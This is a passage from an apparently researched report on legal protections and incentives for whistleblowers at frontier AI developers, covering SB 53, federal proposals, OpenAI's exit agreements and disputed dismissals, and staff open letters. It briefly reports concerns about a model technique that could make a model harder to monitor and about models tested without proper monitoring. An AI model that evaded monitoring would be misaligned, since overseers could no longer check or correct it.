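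The bill has support but has made little progress on its own. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter in which 22 groups urged the Senate committee responsible for labour to back the bill. *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), on the vote-tracking site wtfvote.us, lists referral to that committee as the latest action. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that the bill also has to compete with dozens of others on AI.

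The whistleblower bill's best chance of passing has been as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill. On 8 December, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text. The protections will have no force unless the version that becomes law includes them.

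A separate proposal could leave some staff worse off. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would set national rules much like California's for frontier developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Trahan's office, lists reinstatement, double back pay and compensation as remedies for employees and independent contractors if a company retaliates. But the bill would protect only reports that someone has violated federal AI law.

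The draft would also block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* predicts that this would affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 most. Section 1102.5 should survive because it applies to all industries. SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic risk is less certain to survive, since a company could argue that it is part of a law on developing models. If the company won, a Californian contractor would gain the right to report the missing test, but the researcher would lose her right to report the high threshold.

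### Three people with the same worry

Suppose three people at one large developer know about both problems, the missing test and the high threshold. One is a safety researcher employed in San Francisco, another is a freelancer in California whom the company pays to test its models, and the third is an engineer employed in Dublin.

| | Researcher in San Francisco | Freelance tester in California | Engineer in Dublin |
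|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the missing test to an authority | Protected | Probably unprotected, unless a court treats her as an employee | Protected |
| Reports the high threshold to an authority | Protected if she has reasonable cause to believe it creates a catastrophic danger | Probably unprotected | Protected if he reasonably believes it endangers someone's health or safety |
| Goes to the press | No explicit protection | No explicit protection | Protected in limited circumstances |

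The researcher's main difficulty is that warning people is her job. Lawyers call warnings that people give as part of their ordinary work "duty speech", and American courts have sometimes given them little protection. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect what government employees say as part of their official duties.

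Section 1102.5 avoids this problem for reports of law-breaking. Its text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes § 1102.5*, covers a disclosure whether or not making it is part of the employee's job. SB 53's own section has no such wording, so a company could argue that the legislature left it out on purpose and that a tester's routine report about a catastrophic risk is unprotected. This argument should fail, because SB 53 defines covered employees by their responsibility for risk, and the section would protect almost nothing if their ordinary warnings didn't count. Even so, the researcher would rather not have to litigate the question.

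Duty speech also makes retaliation harder to prove. If someone who has never complained before loses her job a week after calling the Attorney General, she can point to the timing as evidence. If a researcher writes a critical report every month, her manager can say that the last one was no different from the others. When she thinks a result shows a breach or a catastrophic danger, she would be wise to say so clearly in writing, so that her report doesn't look like routine work.

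A freelancer may know as much as an employed researcher but has far less protection, because California's whistleblower laws cover employees. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch think a good lawyer could argue that some contractors qualify. The Institute for Law & AI considers this most plausible for people who work full-time for one company on long contracts. A freelancer who tests models for two weeks would have a weak case.

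An evaluator who works for an outside company has an employee's rights against that company, but the developer can still cancel the company's contract or cut off her access. Ganz and Koch report that legislators removed protections for outside evaluators from SB 53 at the last minute, so confidentiality agreements can stop evaluators from reporting even a grave danger to a regulator. The federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would help many of these people, but the bill text from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office defines an employer as someone who pays for work, which leaves out unpaid testers, such as some academics.

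The engineer in Dublin is in the strongest legal position. Irish law covers wrongdoing abroad as well as in Ireland, so he can report a danger in a model that colleagues are training in California. The law excludes matters that it is a worker's job to detect, unless they involve an act or omission by the employer, as a skipped test or a reckless launch clearly does. If the company dismisses him after he reports a danger, it has to prove that it had other good reasons, and he can win up to five years' pay if it fails. However, he probably knows less than his colleagues in San Francisco, because the main decisions about the model are made there.

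Immigration status can weaken all these protections. A researcher on an H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another employer to sponsor her, change her status or leave the United States. A retaliation case usually takes much longer. California can't extend her stay, so the temporary court order under SB 53 may be her only useful remedy. A non-EU engineer in Dublin may also depend on a work permit tied to his employer.

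Another gap in protection concerns pay in company shares. Most leading AI developers have been private companies, and their staff could often sell shares only when the company arranged a sale. A company could exclude a whistleblower from the next sale without dismissing her or cutting her salary. Sayidali and colleagues warn that a court might not treat the loss of shares as retaliation under the federal proposals, or might consider the shares' value too speculative. They suggest adding a sentence that names clawing back shares as retaliation. SB 53 doesn't mention clawbacks either.

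Confidentiality agreements can silence people even when no court would enforce them. Sayidali and colleagues cite a federal report from March 2026, which found that broad ones discourage reporting because employees don't know the agreements are unenforceable. The federal AI proposals would let a whistleblower defend herself against such an agreement, but they wouldn't punish a company for writing it. The SEC already punishes companies for this in finance, once with an $18 million penalty. California's SB 53 forbids developers to sign contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, but the ban needs larger fines to have much effect.

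### Trade secrets and vague standards

Companies have good reason to worry that reports will expose their secrets. A report on a dangerous model could include test results, details of its training or a way around its safeguards, which rivals and foreign intelligence services would like to have. The more officials who can receive such reports, the greater the risk that someone will steal or leak them.

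SB 53 reduces much of the risk of exposing confidential information by limiting who can receive a report. Covered employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing one on. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also protects people from trade secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. The act covers contractors too, but it doesn't stop a company from ending their contracts. It also doesn't clearly protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

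Improving security at the agency that receives reports is more sensible than banning outside reports. A ban would protect secrets better, but it would leave staff with nowhere to report problems with their own leaders. The Institute for Law & AI found that SB 53 doesn't require anonymity or confidentiality for reports to the Attorney General. A secure channel like the AI Office's would reassure both companies and staff.

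The vague standards worry both companies and employees. Companies can't be sure which employees SB 53 covers or which concerns count. Luskin argues on the employees' side that phrases such as "materially contribute" will lead to long and expensive lawsuits, and that whistleblowers will have to show more than an honest belief. She is right about the second point, although she makes the standard sound harsher than it is. Employees with reasonable cause for their belief are protected even if the danger turns out not to be real. But they need reasonable cause to expect harm on an enormous scale, and nobody has much experience estimating that for AI.

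The federal bill's standard would be easier to use. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has protected government employees' reports of "substantial and specific" danger for decades, and that courts haven't required a catastrophe. A broader standard would probably bring in more weak reports. The Institute for Law & AI sees some advantage in California's approach, since the people responsible for managing risk are likely to be well informed. But when few people are eligible, an anonymous reporter is easier to identify. Officials can discard a weak report in an afternoon, so it seems better to accept more of them than to frighten off someone who has found a real danger.

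### Can the authorities act on a report?

Suppose the researcher in San Francisco takes her results to the Attorney General two weeks before the launch. To understand them, an official might first need three things that the company has and the state may lack: a virologist to judge how much the model's answers would help a novice, an AI specialist to check the test, and access to the model to repeat it.

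Ganz and Koch wrote that California's government had barely any AI expertise, though the Attorney General's office had announced it was hiring an expert. They cite a survey by AIWI, which Koch founded, in which every respondent from a frontier developer had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They don't say how many people answered, so the survey is weak evidence. Even so, one new expert would not be enough to judge several companies' most advanced models.

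A bigger problem is that officials may be unable to do anything about the danger, even though SB 53 protects the researcher who reports it to them. The Attorney General can sue for a penalty if the company skipped a test that its framework required. But the Institute for Law & AI finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the company followed its framework and the threshold is too high. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make them change what they do. The Institute also found that no federal authority had established jurisdiction over these risks.

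Ganz and Koch hope that the Office of Emergency Services will specify in detail what companies must assess, so that the burden of warning falls less on individual employees. The statute only weakly supports this idea. It tells the office to create a way for developers to submit summaries of their assessments, but it doesn't expressly let the office decide what those assessments must cover.

The European AI Office has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The researcher can send her concern there from San Francisco, but SB 53 doesn't list foreign authorities among its protected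 recipients, so her employer could dismiss her for it even if the AI Office used her information.

The Great American AI Act would give American officials some of what they lack. It would let federal and state attorneys general ask a court to stop violations. But a court could only act on a violation, so this might not help if a threshold is too high without breaking the law. The act would also authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, and let it pay technical experts more than normal government salaries. Under the draft, licensed outside auditors would judge whether a company's framework is adequate, so the researcher's concern would have a better chance of reaching someone who can assess it.

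From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about the reports the office has reviewed from covered employees. This information should give the first official indication of whether AI staff use the law. The law does not require the Attorney General to say how many reports led a company to change anything.

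## What does speaking up cost an AI employee?

The Attorney General's yearly information will cover employees who reported something, but it can't cover those who saw a danger and kept quiet because they were worried about money. For an engineer at a frontier developer, the largest measurable loss from speaking up is usually the pay she would give up if the company dismissed her, much of it in shares she doesn't own yet. An employer can also retaliate in milder ways, such as leaving her out of meetings, and she loses something by speaking up even if nobody retaliates.

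### What puts people off

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares that vest, meaning that the employee comes to own them in stages, usually over several years. Someone who leaves early normally forfeits whatever hasn't vested. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported data in which median total pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) in equity. People choose whether to report their pay, so the true median could be quite different. An engineer who earns the reported median, gets half of it in shares and has two more years of them to vest would lose about $557,000 in shares, as well as her salary, if the company dismissed her today. If the shares had doubled in value since the company granted them, she would lose about twice that amount in shares.

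At-will employment also makes retaliation hard to prove. An engineer who is fired after reporting the missing virus test may never get a written explanation that she can challenge. California law can help her a little, because it now presumes that punishment within 90 days of a protected report is retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. An employer could avoid that presumption by waiting more than 90 days to punish her.

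Foreign staff also risk their right to stay in the country, because other companies may hesitate to sponsor someone in the middle of a public dispute. Ganz and Koch add that losing a visa can make it harder to bring and defend a retaliation claim in court.

Confidentiality agreements add the fear of a lawsuit and make it harder to get a second opinion. If the engineer isn't sure how much it matters that her colleagues tested an earlier version, the obvious step is to ask a friend who is a virologist, but her contract probably forbids that.

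The effect of loyalty is harder to measure. The employee may like the colleagues who ran the wrong test, and reporting the missing one could get them into trouble. She may also believe in the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, said he had joined with "substantial hope" that the company would behave more responsibly as its technology advanced. An employee who still has that hope has a reason to stay quiet about a moderate problem, since she might do more good by keeping her job than by losing it over that problem. This argument has some merit, but it will apply equally next year, when the problem may be worse.

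Finally, an employee may think that speaking up will change nothing. Ganz and Koch call this belief the primary deterrent to whistleblowing, and a recent case shows why staff might hold it. According to TNW's *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (2026), a letter from members of Congress cites a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to be quick to avoid delaying the models' release.

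Staff may be too pessimistic about whether managers act on warnings, because the cases they hear about are a biased sample. An ignored warning becomes news when something goes wrong, but if a manager hears about a missing test and runs it that afternoon, hardly anyone finds out.

### A rough way to weigh the decision

A simple model brings most of these costs together. Reporting is worthwhile to the employee if

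p × B > r × L × (1 − c) + k

On the left, p is the chance that her report changes the outcome, and B is the value she places on that change. On the right, r is the chance of retaliation, L is what she would lose from it, and c is the share of that loss she would eventually recover, for example in court. The fixed term, k, is what she loses whether or not anyone retaliates, such as legal fees, time and strained friendships.

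As an invented example, suppose retaliation would cost her $1.5 million ($1.1 million in unvested shares and $400,000 in lost salary) and she puts the chance of it at 30%. If she could recover nothing, her expected loss would be 0.3 × $1.5 million, or $450,000. If she could recover 70% of what she lost, it would be $135,000. Adding a fixed cost of $50,000 brings the right-hand side to $500,000 without recovery and $185,000 with it.

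If her report has a 10% chance of changing the outcome, she would have to value the change at more than $5 million to report without any prospect of recovery, or more than $1.85 million with that prospect. B is the amount of her own money she would give up for the change, and few people can give up $5 million, even for something worth vastly more to the world, such as preventing a pandemic.

If an employee would give up $1.5 million by reporting, she should report only if the chance of success is above about 33% without recovery, or about 12% with it. The basic case for protecting whistleblowers is that they bear nearly all the cost of a good report, even though nearly all the benefit goes to the public.

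Doubling the chance that a report succeeds does as much to make reporting worthwhile for an employee as halving all the downsides combined. So a company or regulator that wants more reports can get them by visibly acting on the ones it receives, as well as by protecting the people who make them.

The model equates a 30% chance of losing $1.5 million with a certain loss of $450,000, but someone with children and a large mortgage would be right to consider the first worse. Recovery is also uncertain and slow. An average recovery of 70% could mean that seven plaintiffs in ten get everything back after several years and the other three get nothing.

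The terms also affect one another. An anonymous report reduces the chance of retaliation, but it may be less likely to succeed if investigators can't question the sender. Going to the press might make success more likely, but in California the employee would probably lose the legal protection that makes recovery possible.

If the engineer is wrong, her report delays a safe model and puts her colleagues through a needless investigation, so she should lower B to reflect her doubts. But the calculation also leaves out the harm that silence could do to her. If she says nothing about the missing test and later reads about an outbreak, she will feel guilty, and her career may suffer too.

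The value and risk of reporting also depend on what colleagues do. A report adds little if a colleague is already submitting one. But if ten colleagues sign the same report, each runs a much smaller risk because the company can't easily fire them all.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees who leave a job ordinarily lose their unvested shares, but in May 2024 news broke that OpenAI had been threatening to take vested shares, which people had already earned. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes how the company pressed departing employees to sign very broad non-disparagement and confidentiality terms or lose that equity. Those who signed would have had to avoid criticising OpenAI indefinitely, even on the basis of publicly known facts.

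Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left OpenAI in April 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*, he said the money he was giving up was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He ultimately kept his shares, but he didn't know he would when he refused. The confidentiality terms he had signed when OpenAI hired him still limited what he could say.

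OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. It later said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. That defence is weaker than it sounds, because whenever someone signed and kept quiet, the threat had worked and the company had no reason to cancel their equity. When asked whether it would also give up other ways to penalise critics, such as keeping them out of private share sales, OpenAI repeated its promise about vested equity.

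In August 2024, Senator Chuck Grassley demanded that OpenAI provide documents proving that its staff could take concerns to federal regulators without penalty (Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff*, 2024). Bullock and Arnold point out that one company's promise did not change the law, so any other developer could still write similar terms. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 complaint about Meta suggests that the problem persists.

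The dispute led to the "Right to Warn" letter of 4 June 2024. Eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind signed it, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws left out many AI risks, and they asked advanced AI companies to commit to four principles:

- The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by taking away vested pay.
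- It will give current and former staff an anonymous way to take concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
- It will support open criticism and let staff raise these concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

Platformer complained that the signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. The complaint is reasonable, though the signatories were objecting to confidentiality agreements, which can prevent such disclosures. An outsider couldn't tell whether they were withholding strong evidence or had little.

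The demand about publishing confidential information is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide for herself whether the other routes had failed and could not undo the disclosure. The signatories partly addressed these concerns by accepting that staff should first use an adequate confidential process if one exists. OpenAI's current policy still treats media leaks as misconduct.

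### Two disputed dismissals

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the team studying how to control AI systems more capable than people. Fortune (2024) reported that the reason was leaking. Aschenbrenner gave his own account that June, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses at length in *OpenAI #8*.

Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop a foreign government from stealing its most important secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some board members, and the company gave him a formal warning. He was accused of leaking a different document, a set of ideas about preparing for advanced AI, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that sharing documents like this was normal at the time. He also said the company told him that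 the security memo was a major reason it dismissed him instead of warning him again.

OpenAI said the security concerns he raised did not lead to his departure, and disputed his description of its security. Both sides agree that he sent a document to outsiders. They disagree about whether it was confidential and whether OpenAI would have dismissed him over it if he had never written to the board. Examining the document could settle only the first question.

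In February 2026, KFGO, an American radio station, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had dismissed a top safety executive after she opposed the planned release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. The company said it had dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

In both cases OpenAI gave a reason unrelated to the warning. A company would probably do that whether it had a good reason or was inventing an excuse, so the stated reasons don't help much in telling which was true.

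### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside the company's procedures. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

A week later, the three published a four-page letter. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) relays a report that they addressed it to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two internal bodies, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Each of them also described online what the company had told them. The table draws on Bot Mutiny, NPR and Forlini's *Controversy swirls over ‘abrupt’ firing of OpenAI safety team members* (2026).

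| | Role | Reason the person reports being given | The person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Safety researcher and technical contact for METR's investigation | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
| Mikita Balesni | Safety researcher who also worked on keeping AI models open to monitoring | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
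| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked |

Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. According to the letter, Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang said she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive "within minutes".

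The three also denied being the source for a 1 September article on the news site The Information about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that could make the model harder to monitor. As for METR, they wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that internal policies "were being developed in real time". If that is right, it may be hard to say which rules applied to Korbak when he talked to METR.

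OpenAI gives a different account. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including a number of clear violations of its policies on handling information. It told NPR that the three had each violated policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. That wording suggests that their work with the group was only part of the case against them. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with reporters, a research leader praised the three for their contributions to safety and denied that the company dismisses people for raising concerns. On 9 October, OpenAI publicly called their conduct a breach of trust.

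Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). All three had posted in September about safety or about slowing down the most advanced AI. The posts fit his explanation but are weak evidence on their own, because many other people at AI companies had been calling for a slowdown since July.

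Neither side disputes that all three worked on safety, that Korbak dealt with METR on OpenAI's behalf, or that Wang opened an email that was not meant for her. Both sides also say they want the same things for the future, including outside evaluators inside the company and models that people can monitor. In its public statements, OpenAI did not say which rules each person had broken or what information was involved.

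Later in October, TNW reported that OpenAI dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted app. Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, was one of the outsiders who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) adds that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs, which they deny. It also mentions the earlier arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. If that arrest was recent, it may have made the company quicker to suspect its own staff.

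Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and sought a promise that it would not dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. The signatories were in the minority party and could not force a reply by themselves.

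Even if the three are right about the facts, California's law probably doesn't protect sharing information with private outsiders. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes Bullock's view that the law probably shouldn't protect it. He added that this didn't make the dismissals right, and that he would reserve judgement until he knew more.

### What evidence would settle it?

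The messages would be the most direct evidence, but some of them may no longer exist. Disappearing messages protect a source whose employer searches for evidence, but they can also erase the proof that she did nothing wrong. Greenblatt could describe what the three told him, though he is not a neutral witness. OpenAI could show an independent reader the secrets it thinks the three passed on, and that reader could check whether Greenblatt already had permission to see them as part of the investigation.

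OpenAI's account of Korbak's case becomes much stronger if it had told him in writing to send METR only approved documents and he sent others, while his becomes much stronger if his managers knew how he was dealing with METR and didn't object. For Wang, the IT department should have a record of her request to remove the access, and the executive should have the message she says she sent. Mail logs would show how many messages she opened.

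The date OpenAI opened its inquiry would also be useful evidence. If the inquiry began before the September posts, it could not have been a response to them, although the company might still have been unhappy about something earlier.

Both accounts could be partly true if OpenAI found real breaches but punished them more harshly because the three were outspoken. The best test would be to compare their treatment with that of other staff. If product staff who kept old inbox access or used disappearing messages with outsiders received only a warning, OpenAI would appear to have singled out the safety staff. The charge of retaliation would be much weaker if OpenAI had dismissed those product staff too.

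OpenAI could give all this to an outside lawyer chosen jointly with the three. The lawyer could then publish a conclusion without revealing any secrets. The company may have legal reasons for saying little about former employees, but Balesni has publicly invited it to send its specific concerns to the three directly.

OpenAI's remaining staff have to guess what could get them fired. Those who know only that a colleague lost his job over "the way he communicated" may stop talking to evaluators altogether, whereas a specific reason, such as sending a particular forbidden document, would let them avoid doing the same. In terms of the model, the dismissals make colleagues expect a higher chance of retaliation, whether or not the dismissals were justified. OpenAI could reduce that effect by naming the rules involved.

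### What makes speaking up cheaper?

Legal help reduces the fixed cost. AIWI offers defence grants to AI whistleblowers, and its contact hub connects insiders with specialised lawyers, many of whom work for free. In the invented example, a grant covering the full $50,000 fixed cost would save the engineer far less than she would gain from a good chance of recovering her losses. But she probably won't recover much without a lawyer, so the grant is worth more than $50,000 to her. Legal advice helps most before she reports, while she can still choose whom to tell and what to leave out.

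Independent advice can help the engineer find out whether she is right. AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion that lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information. The insider and the service choose the experts together. The engineer could ask whether a virus test on one version of a model is good evidence about a later version that had more training in biology. She wouldn't need to name the company or share a result, and a good answer would either reassure her or make her report more convincing.

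This works less well for the researcher who thinks her company's danger threshold is too high. An expert would probably need to see the model's answers to judge how much they would help a novice, and those answers are secret and dangerous. She would do better to ask a general question first, such as what help novices usually lack, and to share the results only with someone she is legally allowed to tell.

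Protecting equity would reduce a whistleblower's financial risk the most. Ganz and Koch think a whistleblower could probably recover lost shares under existing case law, but they want that right written explicitly into statute. In the example, shares make up $1.1 million of the $1.5 million loss. If a court restored only the lost salary, the engineer's expected loss would still be 0.3 × $1.1 million, or $330,000. If it restored the shares as well, she would be left mainly with the delay and the stress. Ganz and Koch also propose letting foreign whistleblowers stay in the country temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe that the wrongdoing they reported took place.

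A company could protect employees' equity without waiting for a new law. It could promise in its employment contracts that if it dismisses someone who has recently reported a safety concern, her shares will keep vesting until an independent arbitrator has reviewed the case. An employee who expects to lose her job for poor work could then file a weak report to keep her shares. To deal with this, the company could have a third party hold the shares and release them to her only if the arbitrator finds that the report was reasonable and contributed to her dismissal.

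## Do open letters and resignations change what companies do?

Engineers run less risk when they speak up together than alone, and a group can put pressure on a company that one person can't. Staff have changed companies' decisions several times since 2018, mostly when the company badly needed their labour or lost little by giving way. But their biggest victory, at OpenAI in 2023, reversed the board's attempt to remove the chief executive.

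### What a group can do that one person can't

Suppose 30 of the 40 people preparing a release sign a letter refusing to finish it until someone runs the missing virus test. The company could easily replace one engineer, but if it dismissed all 30, it couldn't finish the release. Staff also don't need to reveal any test results to ask management to test the final version of every model, so they can sign without breaking their confidentiality agreements. The drawback is that outsiders learn that many well-informed people are worried, but have little evidence to check whether those people are right.

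Even when 30 employees support an open letter, each may be reluctant to sign first. Organisers can address this by collecting names privately and publishing the letter only once they have, say, 25.

Protesting as a group doesn't always protect employees from dismissal. In April 2024, Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, a small loss for a company with around 180,000 staff. American labour law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, but it excludes supervisors and may not cover protests about danger to the public.

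AI is also changing how much a walkout would hurt a company. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck because somebody has to direct the agents and check their output. Losing most of its staff would therefore still cripple Anthropic, but losing a few probably matters less than it used to.

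| Episode | What staff wanted | Who took part | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Google to cancel a Pentagon contract and never build technology for war | About 4,000 signed a letter; about a dozen resigned | Google let the contract lapse and ruled out AI weapons, until 2025 |
| OpenAI crisis, 2023 | The board to reinstate Sam Altman and resign | 738 of about 770 employees | Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors left |
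| Pentagon dispute, 2026 | Google and OpenAI to keep the limits on military use that Anthropic was defending | At first, more than 300 people at Google and 60 at OpenAI | OpenAI signed its own deal, then tightened it |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The US government to help develop ways of slowing AI | 1,171 employees of several companies | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | AI companies to stop racing towards superintelligence | One person, with several colleagues agreeing in public | Dozens of members of Congress called for action |

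### Google and Project Maven

Under Project Maven, Google supplied AI that helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. In spring 2018, employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should not be in the business of war. On 1 June, the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. She reportedly said the backlash had been terrible for the company. A week later, Google published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, though it kept working with the military in other areas.

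This is the clearest case of staff changing a company's decision, because an executive reportedly gave their protest as a reason. Fewer than one employee in 20 had signed the letter. But AI researchers were scarce, and Google could keep them happy by giving up a contract that was worth little at the time, although internal emails suggested that it might eventually bring in $250 million a year.

The victory also wore off. In February 2025, Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles.

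### How OpenAI's staff overruled its board

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Much of the directors' evidence came from two of the company's most senior people: Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist and himself a director, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He said that most of the screenshots in it came from Murati, and that he sent it as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak.

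Up to this point, internal oversight had worked much as it should. Insiders with excellent access took their concerns to the only body that could remove the chief executive, which then did so.

The directors then told staff almost nothing about why they had dismissed Altman. According to Hagey's book *The Optimist*, they were partly trying to protect their sources. On 20 November, employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered jobs to all of them, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Murati and Sutskever signed it, and Sutskever publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. Only one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman kept his seat.

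One reading is that the staff were right, because the directors had put the whole company at risk without giving a reason anyone could assess. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, gives this some support. It found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of worries about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. But OpenAI published only the summary, and directors who had joined the board in the settlement oversaw the review.

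Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, gave a very different account in a 2024 podcast interview. She said Altman had withheld information from the board for years and misinformed it about the company's safety processes. She also said staff had heard that the only possible outcomes were Altman's return or the company's destruction. If so, the letter is weak evidence of whether staff trusted him.

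A third explanation is money. Employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Microsoft's offer also made signing the threat less risky. Some employees later told reporters that they had felt pressure to sign and did not want to work for Microsoft. The number who would have left could therefore be far below 738, but the threat was never tested because the board gave way.

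All three explanations are probably true of some signatories. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not run OpenAI without its employees, whatever their motives. Sutskever testified that he had expected them not to feel strongly either way, which was a serious mistake. A board that plans to remove a chief executive should be ready to explain its decision to staff the same day, and should agree in advance with its sources on what it can reveal.

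The crisis is also a reason not to rely on staff to restrain a dangerous leader. Staff can threaten to quit to protect a leader as easily as to stop one. They are likely to back him if they know and like him, he has made them rich, and the evidence against him is secret.

### The letters on military use

In February 2026, the Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic drop its bans on military use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the government told federal agencies to stop using the company's products and labelled it a risk to the military's supply chain.

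Staff at Google and OpenAI took Anthropic's side in an open letter. They asked their leaders to insist on the same limits, and argued that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in. Altman said he shared Anthropic's limits. But on the night the Pentagon's deadline passed, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work.

Critics inside and outside OpenAI thought the agreement's wording was too loose. Within days, Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed, and the company added an explicit ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans. This was a real concession, but staff deserve only part of the credit because customers and the press were also complaining. OpenAI's head of robotics still resigned over the agreement, which stayed in force.

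Google's employees achieved less this April than they had in 2018. More than 600 of them asked Pichai to refuse classified military work, but the company reportedly signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon that same week. Far fewer employees had signed than in the 2018 Maven campaign. Google also had more to lose by refusing, as the government's recent treatment of Anthropic had shown.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

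The July 2026 letter had the most prominent signatories of the five. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among those who had signed the letter when it appeared on 28 July. NPR reported that the word "pacing" came from Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety staff OpenAI dismissed in October.

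*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than people could understand or control them. Its signatories argued that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing the whole field, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

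The July letter demanded much less than the Maven letter. Google had to give up a contract to satisfy its staff, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI could endorse the July letter without changing anything they did. No one threatened to stop work, either. Even if every signatory had worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, they would have been only about an eighth of the two companies' combined staff.

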